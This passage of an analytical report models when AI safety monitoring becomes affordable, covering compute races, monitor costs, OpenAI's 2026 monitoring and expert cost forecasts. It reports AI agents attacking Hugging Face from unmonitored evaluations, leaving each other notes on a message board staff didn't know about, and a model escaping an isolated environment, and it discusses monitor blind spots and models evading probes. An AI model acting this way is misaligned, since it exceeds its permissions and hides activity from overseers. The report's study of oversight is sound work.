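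A developer's chance *q* of winning is its share of total performance. The winner gets a prize of 1 if nobody causes a disaster. With *σ* as the chance of no disaster, *d* as the damage each developer suffers from one and *r* as the price of compute, the expected payoff is

*σq* − (1 − *σ*)*d* − *r*(*X*ₚ + *X*ₛ).

Each developer picks the two amounts of compute that maximise this, given what the others pick.

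Cheaper compute lets everyone buy more *X*ₚ and *X*ₛ. If a developer doubles both, its safety odds change by a factor of 2^(*α* − *θβ*), so they improve when *θ* is below *α*/*β* and worsen when it is above. Jensen and colleagues find the same threshold when identical developers respond to one another, with cheaper compute making disaster more likely if and only if *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*.

Safety and safety spending can move in opposite directions. The table shows an example with two identical developers, where *α* = *β* = 0.5 and *d* = 0. Each developer starts with a 90% chance of causing no disaster, and then the price of compute halves.

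| *θ* | Chance of no disaster | Safety spending relative to performance spending | Dollars spent on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% → 85% | 20% → 16% | down 17% |
| 1 | 81% → 81% | 25% → 25% | unchanged |
| 2 | 81% → 78% | 33% → 43% | up 11% |

When *θ* is 0, cheaper compute makes the system safer, so further safety is worth less and developers shift money towards performance. When *θ* is 2, each gain in performance makes safety harder to achieve. Developers then spend more on safety, but not enough to restore the earlier odds of a safe outcome.

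The middle column resembles an overhead and changes with the price of compute. Holding the threshold at 20% for ten years while compute prices fall is therefore a strong assumption. In the top row, the threshold would fall along with the cost, so the cost would cross it later than forecast.

The model also shows why a developer may refuse to move compute from performance to safety unless its rival does too. With *β* = 0.5, moving a tenth of its performance compute lowers its chance of winning from 50% to 48.7%, but the chance stays at 50% if its rival does the same. Caution also helps less when the rival is careless. Raising one developer's chance of causing no disaster from 90% to 95% adds 4.5 percentage points to the overall chance of no disaster if the rival's chance is 90%, but only 2.5 if it is 50%.

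This makes subsidies unreliable. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough discount for one developer can make disaster arbitrarily unlikely, because nobody else can compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. A modest discount may do harm by pushing the other developers to neglect safety, sometimes even when it goes to the more cautious developer. In a plain-language summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen suggests that discounts for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work much better than simple price changes.

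These results are better for finding out what a threshold depends on than for calculating one. The model assumes that compute is the only input, everyone chooses once and at the same time, nobody can leave the race, and the prize doesn't grow with performance. The evidence that safety follows a power law comes from a few benchmarks. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by solving the model for many combinations of values, so they describe these as robust observations rather than mathematical proofs. The model covers the compute used to develop a system, but not the cost of running a monitor whenever the system is used.

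### Buying the most safety per dollar

A developer with a fixed safety budget, as in Redwood Research's model, compares techniques with each other instead of setting a separate threshold for each. In the invented list below, the developer will accept a total overhead of 15%, and the reductions in risk are additive.

| Measure | Overhead | Risk removed | Risk removed per point of overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
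| Probe | 1% | 20% | 20 |
| Stronger isolation from the internet | 4% | 30% | 7.5 |
| Text monitor | 10% | 30% | 3 |

The budget covers all three. An engineer then invents a new access control that costs 5% and removes 15% of the risk, a ratio of 3, and later improves it to remove 18%. The improved version has a better ratio than the text monitor, so only 5 points of the budget remain for the monitor. The monitor's threshold has dropped from 10% to 5%, although the monitor and the budget are unchanged. The developer might still run the monitor on half the traffic.

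Redwood Research gives two reasons why a developer might behave like this. The developer may share the safety advocate's views but be in a hurry, for example because a less careful competitor is a year behind. Or it may care less about the risk but make concessions, up to some overall limit, to employees who could quit. If those employees choose the concessions, they will pick those that improve safety the most. Redwood expects technical progress to enlarge the hurried developer's safety budget, because a developer further ahead gains less from additional speed. It adds that this effect is weaker than it sounds, since advances spread to competitors.

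The model fails when the pressure comes from people with other aims. A company that wants to calm its critics will choose whatever does so at the lowest cost. Outside risk assessors have to focus on what they can justify to their audience, and legislators have to specify verifiable countermeasures in advance. A mediocre monitor that outsiders can inspect could then be chosen over a better one that they can't. Redwood thinks these cases are plausibly the more important ones. In these cases, a forecast that the cost of monitoring will fall below 10% in 2028 is weak evidence of whether anyone will use it, so the forecaster should also ask about political support.

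### Whose compute pays

Gan takes the regulator's perspective, setting a limit on how much customers may lose and calculating how much safety can be gained within that limit. In the starting scenario, a developer gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers over an 18-month period of rapid progress. Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe, which comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is not an estimate of the real risk.

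The limit on customers' losses serves as an affordability threshold. Gan assumes that the value of the service grows with the square root of customers' compute, so customers lose 1 − √(*i*/*i*₀) of that value when their share falls from *i*₀ to *i*. A limit of 11.5% allows their share to fall from 45% to 35.2%. Safety research then gets 14.8%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 58%. Tripling the limit lowers that chance to 41%, and doubling the limit again lowers it only to 31%. Under the 11.5% limit, spending more of the safety compute early reduces the chance to 51%.

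The same formula converts a monitoring overhead into a loss to customers. If compute is fixed, a 20% overhead leaves customers with 1/1.2, or 83%, of the work they had before. They lose 8.7% of the value under the square-root assumption, or 16.7% if value is proportional to compute. An executive who thinks in terms of lost value could therefore give about half the threshold of one who thinks in terms of lost compute, even if both would accept the same overhead.

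The compute could instead come from capability research. In Gan's scenario, each percentage point taken from research delays the end of the period by 0.11 months. Taking compute from research is the smaller sacrifice if customers could not use much of the compute that research will later free up, or if research takes more than 64% of compute to begin with. Gan notes that, according to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its 2026 spending is for uses other than serving paying customers, although that figure includes free users and internal use. Experts asked for a threshold should therefore know which budget the money would come from. Gan's numbers concern safety research, so they can't be used directly for monitoring.

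### Expensive checks on a few actions

An unaffordable technique may become affordable if the developer uses it only on dangerous actions. For example, a technique that multiplies the cost of an action by 100 adds 99 times the original cost. Using it on one action in a thousand raises the total cost by 9.9%, so a developer with a 10% threshold could just afford it.

This works only if a classifier can pick out the dangerous actions beforehand. If *π* is the share of actions that are dangerous, *h* the share of those that the classifier catches, *f* the share of harmless actions that it flags by mistake and *c* its own cost, then

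overhead = *c* + 99 × (*πh* + (1 − *π*)*f*).

With *π* at 0.1%, *h* at 90% and a free classifier, the overhead depends almost entirely on false alarms.

| Harmless actions flagged | Actions given the expensive treatment | Overhead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09% | 8.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.19% | 19% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.1% | 108% |
| 12.2%, as with one laboratory probe | 12.3% | 1,216% |

To stay below 10%, the classifier can flag only about one harmless action in 9,000. It would still miss 100 of the 1,000 dangerous actions in every million actions. An intermediate monitor could help, but if it followed the laboratory probe, it would have to filter out all but about one in 1,100 of the probe's false alarms without letting more dangerous actions through.

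Evidence on how well inexpensive classifiers recognise danger is mixed. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports that probes can efficiently detect reward hacking as it happens. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. Goodfire sells tools for studying models' internal activity, so it has an interest in the result. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both built systems that start with probes, but *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent papers, notes that both target misuse by customers. Neither deals with a model that learns in training to evade the probe.

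Monitors that read a model's reasoning may become less reliable. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes a warning from OpenAI that if monitorability keeps declining as it did with GPT-6 Astra, the company would soon be much less confident that its current systems can detect many kinds of misaligned behaviour. Probes read internal activity instead of written reasoning, so the warning isn't evidence that they are failing, and OpenAI is investigating them as an alternative.

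OpenAI's practice is probably the best evidence. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes probes tuned to flag too much rather than too little. OpenAI also sends a random 5% of the unflagged activity to a model-based reviewer. Where the stakes are highest, in its most advanced training runs and the internal traffic of its coding agent, Codex, OpenAI skips the probes and sends activity straight to the reviewer. A treatment that made each action cost a hundred times as much would add 495% to the total cost if applied to 5% of actions, so the random sample is affordable only because the reviewer costs far less than that. The sample also misses rare failures. If ten dangerous actions get past the probes, there is a 40% chance that it includes at least one of them.

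Developers can avoid much of the recognition problem by sorting actions according to what they can affect. For example, they can send every command that touches the payroll database to the expensive agent, without judging whether the command looks suspicious. But somebody still has to decide in advance which systems are sensitive, and that decision can be wrong.

### What OpenAI's choices reveal

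OpenAI made such a mistake in 2026. Before July, it concentrated its monitoring on the workloads it considered riskiest, which were internal use of its most advanced models and its most advanced training runs. The attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, instead started in internal cybersecurity evaluations where the monitors for misaligned behaviour were not running, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language article on the new system. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the agents left one another notes on a message board that OpenAI's staff didn't know about.

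By 18 August, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks, or about 4% of a year, on its latest models intended for deployment. It had also introduced its mandatory monitoring, at an overhead of roughly 20%. After the incident, OpenAI was therefore willing to accept an overhead of at least 20% on the newly covered workloads, and it might have accepted 40%.

OpenAI's earlier willingness to pay is harder to infer. It may have considered full coverage and found it too expensive, or it may have thought those workloads were safe and never looked into the cost. Besides the incident, OpenAI cites early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and it was also under public criticism. Hugging Face's chief executive, for example, told Fortune that keeping a close watch on agents' logs was "101 of agent monitoring". The jump is real, but nobody can say how much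 of it would have happened without the attack.

OpenAI's close monitoring has lasted for some months. At the end of October, Diario TI reported that OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement-learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's November account of how it manages risk still includes close monitoring as part of internal deployment. Experience may have strengthened the case for paying for it. In September, the monitors caught, within 15 minutes, a model reaching the internet from a supposedly isolated environment. When OpenAI replayed the July incident, the monitors raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point when the agents had broken into Hugging Face, although no outsider has published a check of that test.

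Because all of this concerns internal work, it is weak evidence of what OpenAI, or a smaller competitor, would accept on a commercial product.

A cost model can include such jumps. With the invented system's slow yearly decline factor of 1.2 and a threshold of 8%, the crossing date is 6.7 years away. If there is also a 30% chance each year of an incident that raises the threshold to 20%, the median adoption date is only 1.9 years away, because by then there is a 50% chance that an incident has occurred. In most simulation runs, the developer adopts monitoring after an incident, while the overhead is still well above 8%.

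### Asking for the threshold

Forecasters should ask about the threshold and the cost separately, and usually ask different people. Product managers, finance staff and former executives know better than engineers what a company gives up for safety. A person who answers both questions may also adjust one answer to make the other look reasonable. Developers who expect regulation have a reason to name a low threshold, so the panel needs some members with no stake in the regulation.

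Few people could state a company's threshold outright, but many could judge how it would respond to a price:

> In 2028, monitoring every session of the best-selling coding agent would catch 90% of a stated set of sabotage tasks and add 10% to the agent's running cost. No law requires it, and no major rival does it. What is the chance that the developer monitors every session?

The organisers repeat the question with other overheads. Each answer is the expert's probability that the threshold is at least as high as the overhead in the question. For example, answers of 70% at an overhead of 2%, 50% at 4%, 20% at 10% and 5% at 20% form a distribution with a median of 4%.

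The organisers then change the conditions, and ask policy specialists and trained forecasters how likely each set of conditions is. With a yearly decline factor of 2 and, for simplicity, only the median threshold in each case, the invented system might give:

| Conditions | Probability | Median threshold | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| No law, rivals don't monitor | 50% | 4% | never |
| No law, rivals monitor | 30% | 8% | 1.8 years |
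| A law binds every developer | 20% | 20% | already crossed |

Averaging the thresholds first gives 8.4% and a single adoption date 1.6 years away, which leaves out the 50% chance that the developer never adopts monitoring. The simulation should instead draw a set of conditions, then a threshold from the distribution for those conditions, and then a path for the cost. The engineers should estimate costs under the same conditions, because a law requiring every developer to monitor its agents might also make monitors cheaper as developers gain experience with them.

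The conditions should also include any recent or expected incident, because experts who answer a month after an attack may give much higher thresholds than they would have a month before it. The organisers can ask how long this effect will last. They can also use a checkable version as a seed question, such as whether, in a year, OpenAI will still require monitoring for all tool-using evaluations of its strongest models.

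## How earlier cost forecasts turned out

Nobody has published an elicited forecast of monitoring costs, so evidence on how well the method works has to come from other fields. The longest record is in energy, where researchers have asked experts about future costs since at least 2007 and can now compare some of the answers with what happened. Costs mostly fell faster than the experts expected, and the experts' ranges were too narrow. Forecasts about AI have mostly erred in the same direction, though that record is much shorter.

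### Experts against trend lines

In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021), Jing Meng, Rupert Way and colleagues tested expert forecasts against simple extrapolation. They chose six energy technologies with both expert forecasts and records of actual costs. Starting from various past years, they used four extrapolation methods, each based on either Moore's law or Wright's law, to forecast each technology's cost in 2019, and compared the results with the actual cost.

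The extrapolated ranges contained the 2019 cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* also reports that the extrapolated medians were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies.

Both approaches tended to overestimate costs, with median forecasts above the actual costs for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause was a change across the energy sector, as new policies and market forces pushed costs down faster than before. Extrapolation can't anticipate such a change because it assumes that costs will keep falling at their past rate. Experts may know about plans and prototypes that haven't yet affected prices, so they could have anticipated the change, but these experts mostly didn't.

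Six technologies are too few to establish a general bias. If every forecast were as likely to be too low as too high, and the technologies were independent, there would still be an 11% chance that at least five of the six forecasts were too high. The technologies weren't independent, since the same policies affected several of them. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the six would carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The test also covered forecasts no more than ten years ahead, and some of the experts' ranges contained the actual cost. The researchers therefore warn against concluding that extrapolation beats experts in most cases.

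There is more evidence that experts are overconfident. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) cites reviews of past forecasts in which the true value fell outside the experts' range too often. In its solar power example, the cost in 2019 was already below the lowest values experts had given for 2030. In Meng and colleagues' forecasts of the 2030 costs of ten technologies, the experts' ranges were again generally narrower than the extrapolated ones.

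The way organisers question experts makes some difference. Nemet, Anadon and Verdolini (2016), in *Quantifying the effects of expert selection and elicitation design on experts’ confidence*, found that experts who answered in person were less overconfident. Organisers can interview everyone in person on a monitoring panel of five or ten engineers.

### Two surveys of wind costs

Wind power shows in more detail how a large panel can go wrong, because researchers surveyed experts in 2015 and again in 2020. *Expert elicitation survey on future wind energy costs* (2016) reports the first survey, and *Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports the second. Both surveys covered the levelised cost of energy, which is roughly the lifetime cost of a wind farm divided by the electricity it produces. *Expert Predictions about the Future of Onshore and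 Offshore Wind Energy* (Wiser, Rand and colleagues, 2021) compares the two.

| | 2015 survey | 2020 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Experts invited | 482 | 645 |
| Experts who answered | 163 (34%) | 140 (22%) |
| Starting cost | Optional figure for 2014 | Each expert's own figure for 2019 |
| Median forecast for the 2030s | 24% to 30% lower by 2030 | 17% to 35% lower by 2035 |
| Median forecast for 2050 | 35% to 41% lower | 37% to 49% lower |

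The forecasts are ranges because the experts answered separately for onshore turbines, offshore turbines fixed to the seabed, and floating ones.

The 2015 panel also gave a low-cost forecast and thought there was only a 10% chance that actual costs would fall below it. They did so within five years. *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021), from Berkeley Lab, which led the second survey, says that the experts "got it wrong" and that virtually every other forecast from around 2015 did too.

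The panel's low-cost and high-cost forecasts form an 80% range, which one true value in five should fall outside, so a single miss is weak evidence of overconfidence. But the miss does show that a large panel helps little when its members share an error. They all knew the same history, in which the cost of onshore wind had fallen by 10% to 20% with each doubling of installed capacity. Between 2014 and 2019 it fell by 35% to 46% per doubling. Costs take five doublings to halve at 13% per doubling, the rate implied by the 2020 panel's forecasts, compared with 1.1 to 1.6 doublings at the 2014–2019 rate.

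Berkeley Lab can only speculate about the reasons, but it suggests competitive auctions, rapid growth in turbine size, faster industrialisation of the other parts of a wind farm, and low interest rates and materials prices. Turbine experts had no special ability to predict interest rates, and an engineer who knows exactly how a monitor works may be equally unable to predict a chip shortage.

The two panels predicted similar percentage reductions, but the second panel started from a much lower cost. Its forecast for 2050 was therefore only half as high in dollars, and the middle halves of the two panels' answers barely overlapped. Someone who started from an old figure would have got the dollar forecast wrong even with the right percentage.

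The same mistake could make a monitoring forecast wrong by years. In the invented system, the automated monitors add 10.1% to the agent's cost and human review adds 5%. If the 10.1% is an old figure and the monitors now add half as much, the true overhead is 10.05%. If the monitors' share then falls by a factor of 1.2 a year while human review stays at 5%, the overhead will reach 10% in about three weeks, but a forecaster using the old figure would expect it to take 3.9 years. Organisers should therefore measure the starting value just before the survey or, like the organisers of the 2020 wind survey, require every expert to state one.

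The steep decline in costs has ended since the second survey. The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) put the global average cost of new onshore wind at $34 per megawatt-hour in 2024 (IRENA, 2025) and $33 in 2025 (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026). In *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, Dardour, Ayres and Zamora describe the costs of solar and onshore wind as stabilising, expect slower declines until 2035, and name the cost of capital as the main constraint in many markets. Cheap finance may have helped costs fall below the 2015 forecasts, and expensive finance now has the opposite effect.

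In the United States, costs may even have risen. Berkeley Lab put the average cost of onshore wind in 2021 at $35 per megawatt-hour. In *Land-Based Wind Energy Technology Data Update*, Wiser, Millstein and colleagues (2025) estimate regional averages for plants built in 2023 and 2024, ranging from $40 in most of Texas to $67 in New York. The figures use dollars of different years, so inflation explains part of the increase. The 2020 panel's high-cost forecast had allowed for a near-term rise. Lowering that panel's forecasts to correct for the first panel's error would probably have made them less accurate for the United States, at least so far.

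### Asking about the technology instead of its cost

One response to these results is to ask experts different questions. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* accepts that experts are poor at estimating future costs, especially for new technologies, but argues that they can reliably judge how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising. It links both factors to how fast costs fall.

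In a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024, experts rate the complexity and customisation of each component. The researchers then use records of older technologies to turn each rating into a distribution of experience rates (also called learning rates). Simple, standardised products tend to get cheaper faster than complex, customised ones. For onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%.

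The result is encouraging, but the test was easier than a real forecast. The experts already knew by 2024 that solar panels had become extremely cheap, which may have influenced how they rated the panels' complexity. Wide ranges are also more likely to overlap with the actual costs, so the overlap alone doesn't show that the ranges would be useful for planning.

For monitoring, the method would replace "What will a probe cost in 2028?" with questions an engineer can answer today. Engineers would probably rate a probe as simple but in need of customising for each new model, and a text monitor as more complex but reusable. Monitoring lacks the data for the second step. Energy researchers can look up how quickly dozens of older technologies became cheaper, but no such collection exists for monitors, and records of turbines and solar panels are a doubtful substitute. The ratings could still help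 researchers decide which learning model to weight more heavily in a simulation.

### The tournament's forecasts as model inputs

The closest case in AI is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. In it, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast the price of computing, spending on the largest AI training run and the efficiency of algorithms, among many other things. The Forecasting Research Institute, working with the researcher Rose Hadshar, put these forecasts into the timeline models of Epoch and Ajeya Cotra.

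Hadshar gives the following inputs and results for Epoch's model. The table shows algorithmic progress as a yearly factor, converted from Hadshar's powers of ten. The row for a billion-dollar run is derived from the two rows above it.

| | Epoch | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 1.6 to 4.5 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times | 1.4 to 1.7 times |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million (2023) | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) |
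| Yearly growth in that cost | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
| Years until a run costs $1 billion | 4 to 10 | 32 to 54 | 16 to 51 |
| Median year for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

Growth in spending affected the result most, closely followed by algorithmic progress. Epoch's ranges are 80% intervals, while the tournament's run from the median forecaster's 5% quantile to the median forecaster's 95% quantile. If both groups were equally uncertain, the tournament's ranges would be wider, but they are far narrower. Hadshar also gives a second, higher range for Epoch's algorithmic progress, equivalent to 2.2 to 5.6 times a year, which would make the gap larger.

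The forecasters' written reasons explain some of the caution. Some started from the cost of recent training runs and added a modest multiplier. Others thought that costs had stayed at around $10 million for several years, or that the industry was running out of easy money. One team noted that algorithmic efficiency had improved 44-fold in seven years and argued that such rates usually return to normal.

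Also, about a third of the experts who answered these questions worked in fields such as biosecurity or climate change, rather than on AI or existential risk in general.

For Cotra's model, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the superforecasters' median answers with her own.

| | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Computation that a dollar buys | 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations (2025) | 7 × 10¹⁷ operations (2024) |
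| Time for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Cost of the largest training run | $1 billion (2025) | $35 million (2024) |
| Time for that cost to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Time for better algorithms to halve the computing needed | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Median year for transformative AI | 2040 | about 2090 |

The forecasts differed partly because they covered different things. Cotra allowed for the discounts that large companies get on chips, while the tournament's question was about the retail price. The tournament's question about algorithms was limited to image recognition, and Cotra expected progress on such a narrow task to be faster than progress towards transformative AI.

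The superforecasters were more optimistic about algorithms than Cotra but less optimistic than Epoch. Their inputs gave a median year of 2065 in Epoch's model and about 2090 in Cotra's, so the choice of model alone moved the date by about 25 years. A monitoring forecast could have the same problem. A cost model in which the developer redesigns its monitors every two years could give a much earlier date than one that includes only falling prices, even with identical answers from the experts.

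### How 53% and 3.75% came from the same group

For transformative AI by 2070, the superforecasters' inputs gave 53% in Epoch's model, but their median direct answer was 3.75%.

Much of the difference probably arises because the superforecasters provided only a few of the inputs, while Epoch chose the rest and the structure of the model. The superforecasters also provided only a few of the inputs to Cotra's model, in which the most important input is how much computing it takes to train a transformative system. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* says the forecasters probably would not have accepted her assumptions. A forecaster can expect computing to become cheap without expecting this to produce transformative AI.

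The definition in the direct question was also demanding. AI counted as transformative only if the world economy's output in one year was more than 15% above that of any earlier year. The organisers asked separately about artificial general intelligence, defined as cheap AI systems that can fully substitute for human labour, or a comparably profound transformation. The superforecasters gave that a 13% chance by 2070, more than three times their answer for transformative AI.

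This splits the gap roughly into two parts. The drop from 53% to 13%, a factor of about 4, could reflect doubts about the model. The drop from 13% to 3.75%, a factor of about 3.5, could reflect doubts that even AI able to do all human work would make the economy grow so fast. The split is only illustrative, because these are medians of answers to separate questions and may not all come from the same person.

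Some of the direct answers were also inconsistent. The superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070 but only a 3% chance of growth above 15% by 2100, although both questions used the same definition and the second covered 30 more years. The experts gave 16% and 10%. During the tournament, the experts who took the final survey had given a median answer of 16.9% to the question about 2100. These small inconsistencies can't explain a fourteenfold gap, but they suggest that the direct answers were not precise either.

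Nobody will know until 2070 which figure was closer. Correcting the superforecasters' inputs to Epoch's faster ones wouldn't close the gap, because it raises the model's result from 53% to 76%.

The lesson for a cost study is to ask about the steps between the inputs and the final answer. The organisers could ask experts for separate probabilities that the monitors' cost relative to the agent's halves by 2028, that the total overhead falls to 10%, and that the developer then monitors everything. If the experts agree with the model on the first step but not the second, they probably expect a cost that the model leaves out, such as more human review.

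### What has happened to those inputs since

Some of the tournament's forecasts proved wrong within about a year. In 2023, *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compared the forecasts with Epoch's estimates of current values. A dollar already bought more computing than the superforecasters had expected for 2024, and the true figure was outside their 90% range. Some had used outdated data and unknowingly predicted that the price would rise. A short briefing on current prices could have prevented that.

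The superforecasters also underestimated spending. Their median forecast for the largest training run in 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch put the largest run at $60 million in 2023. At the growth rates the superforecasters expected, spending would not have reached $60 million until between about 2029 and 2033. The experts had forecast $60 million for 2024, a year later than Epoch's figure.

Cotra's forecast was closer on the price of computing, but her forecasts were not all better. She had forecast a $1 billion training run for 2025, and Epoch's 2023 estimate of the cost of the largest run was still less than a tenth of that. In 2022 she had become more doubtful that a $1 billion run would happen by 2025.

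Shortly after the tournament closed, Epoch published an analysis of historical data which found that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given result every 0.75 years. The superforecasters' forecast implied a halving time of 1.6 years. Gundlach and colleagues later estimated a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, which is also above both tournament ranges and within Epoch's. But their estimate supports Epoch's only indirectly, because it describes the cost of running models, while the timeline models require the cost of training them.

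### A more recent panel

A newer group of experts also underestimated AI progress, at least on one benchmark. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The institute asked the panel to forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, almost five years earlier than the panel had forecast. The institute concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

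GPT-5.2 solved five of the test's 15 problems. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked the question, the four leading models had solved one each. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more about 5% of the time, and luck is more likely to produce a record when many models take the test. This score alone would therefore be weak evidence that forecasters underestimated progress. But in an earlier study by the institute, experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

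These forecasts are about AI's abilities, so they are only indirectly relevant to costs. If AI improves faster than experts expect, a small model will be able to catch a fixed catalogue of harmful actions sooner, and the fixed-safety cost will fall faster than forecast. But the agents will also get better at hiding harmful actions, so the keeping-pace cost may rise faster than forecast.

### How much of this applies to monitoring

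The energy studies concern costs in dollars, so it doesn't follow from them that monitoring will become affordable sooner than experts think. If experts underestimate how fast all computing gets cheaper, the mistake largely cancels out of the automated part of the overhead, but not out of human review.

Suppose experts expect the cost of an automated check to fall by a factor of 2 next year and the cost of an agent's action by a factor of 1.5, but the true factors are 4 and 3. The cost of a check relative to an action falls by a factor of 1.33 in both the forecast and the outcome. Reviewers' wages and the share of actions they review stay the same.

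| Invented system after one year | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Automated monitors | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Human review | 7.5% | 15% |
| Overhead | 15.1% | 22.6% |

The experts were too pessimistic about prices, as the energy experts were, but too optimistic about the overhead.

The finding that extrapolation beats experts is also hard to apply to AI safety costs, because extrapolation needs a past record. Token prices have a public record of several years, so forecasters should probably trust the trend more than the panel for those. Monitoring overheads have too short a record for Farmer and Lafond's full error formula, and escalation rates and review times have no record. As CMCC points out, experts are often the only source of information about an emerging technology.

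Energy also has a stable unit of output. Turbines have changed a great deal, and the average new onshore turbine in the United States in 2024 had a rotor 137 metres across, according to Wiser and colleagues. But a megawatt-hour is the same product as it was in 2015, so costs from then and now are comparable. The equivalent for monitoring would be catching nine in ten of an agent's harmful actions, which can become harder as agents improve. Wind developers face a mild version of this problem when they have used up some of the best sites, though sites don't adapt to turbines as agents can learn to evade monitoring. The 2020 panel expected new projects to use sites that were less attractive in some respects, but still expected costs to fall.

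The wind surveys also had much better access to informed people than a monitoring survey is likely to have. Of the 140 experts who answered in 2020, 86 worked for developers, manufacturers or other private companies. In the survey of AI safety measures by Uuk and colleagues, only about six respondents came from industry. Yet the cost forecast from the first wind panel, which was even larger than the 2020 panel, was wrong within five years. Organisers of a monitoring survey should expect errors at least as large. Since they can't know the direction in advance, widening the panel's ranges at both ends is safer than moving its median.
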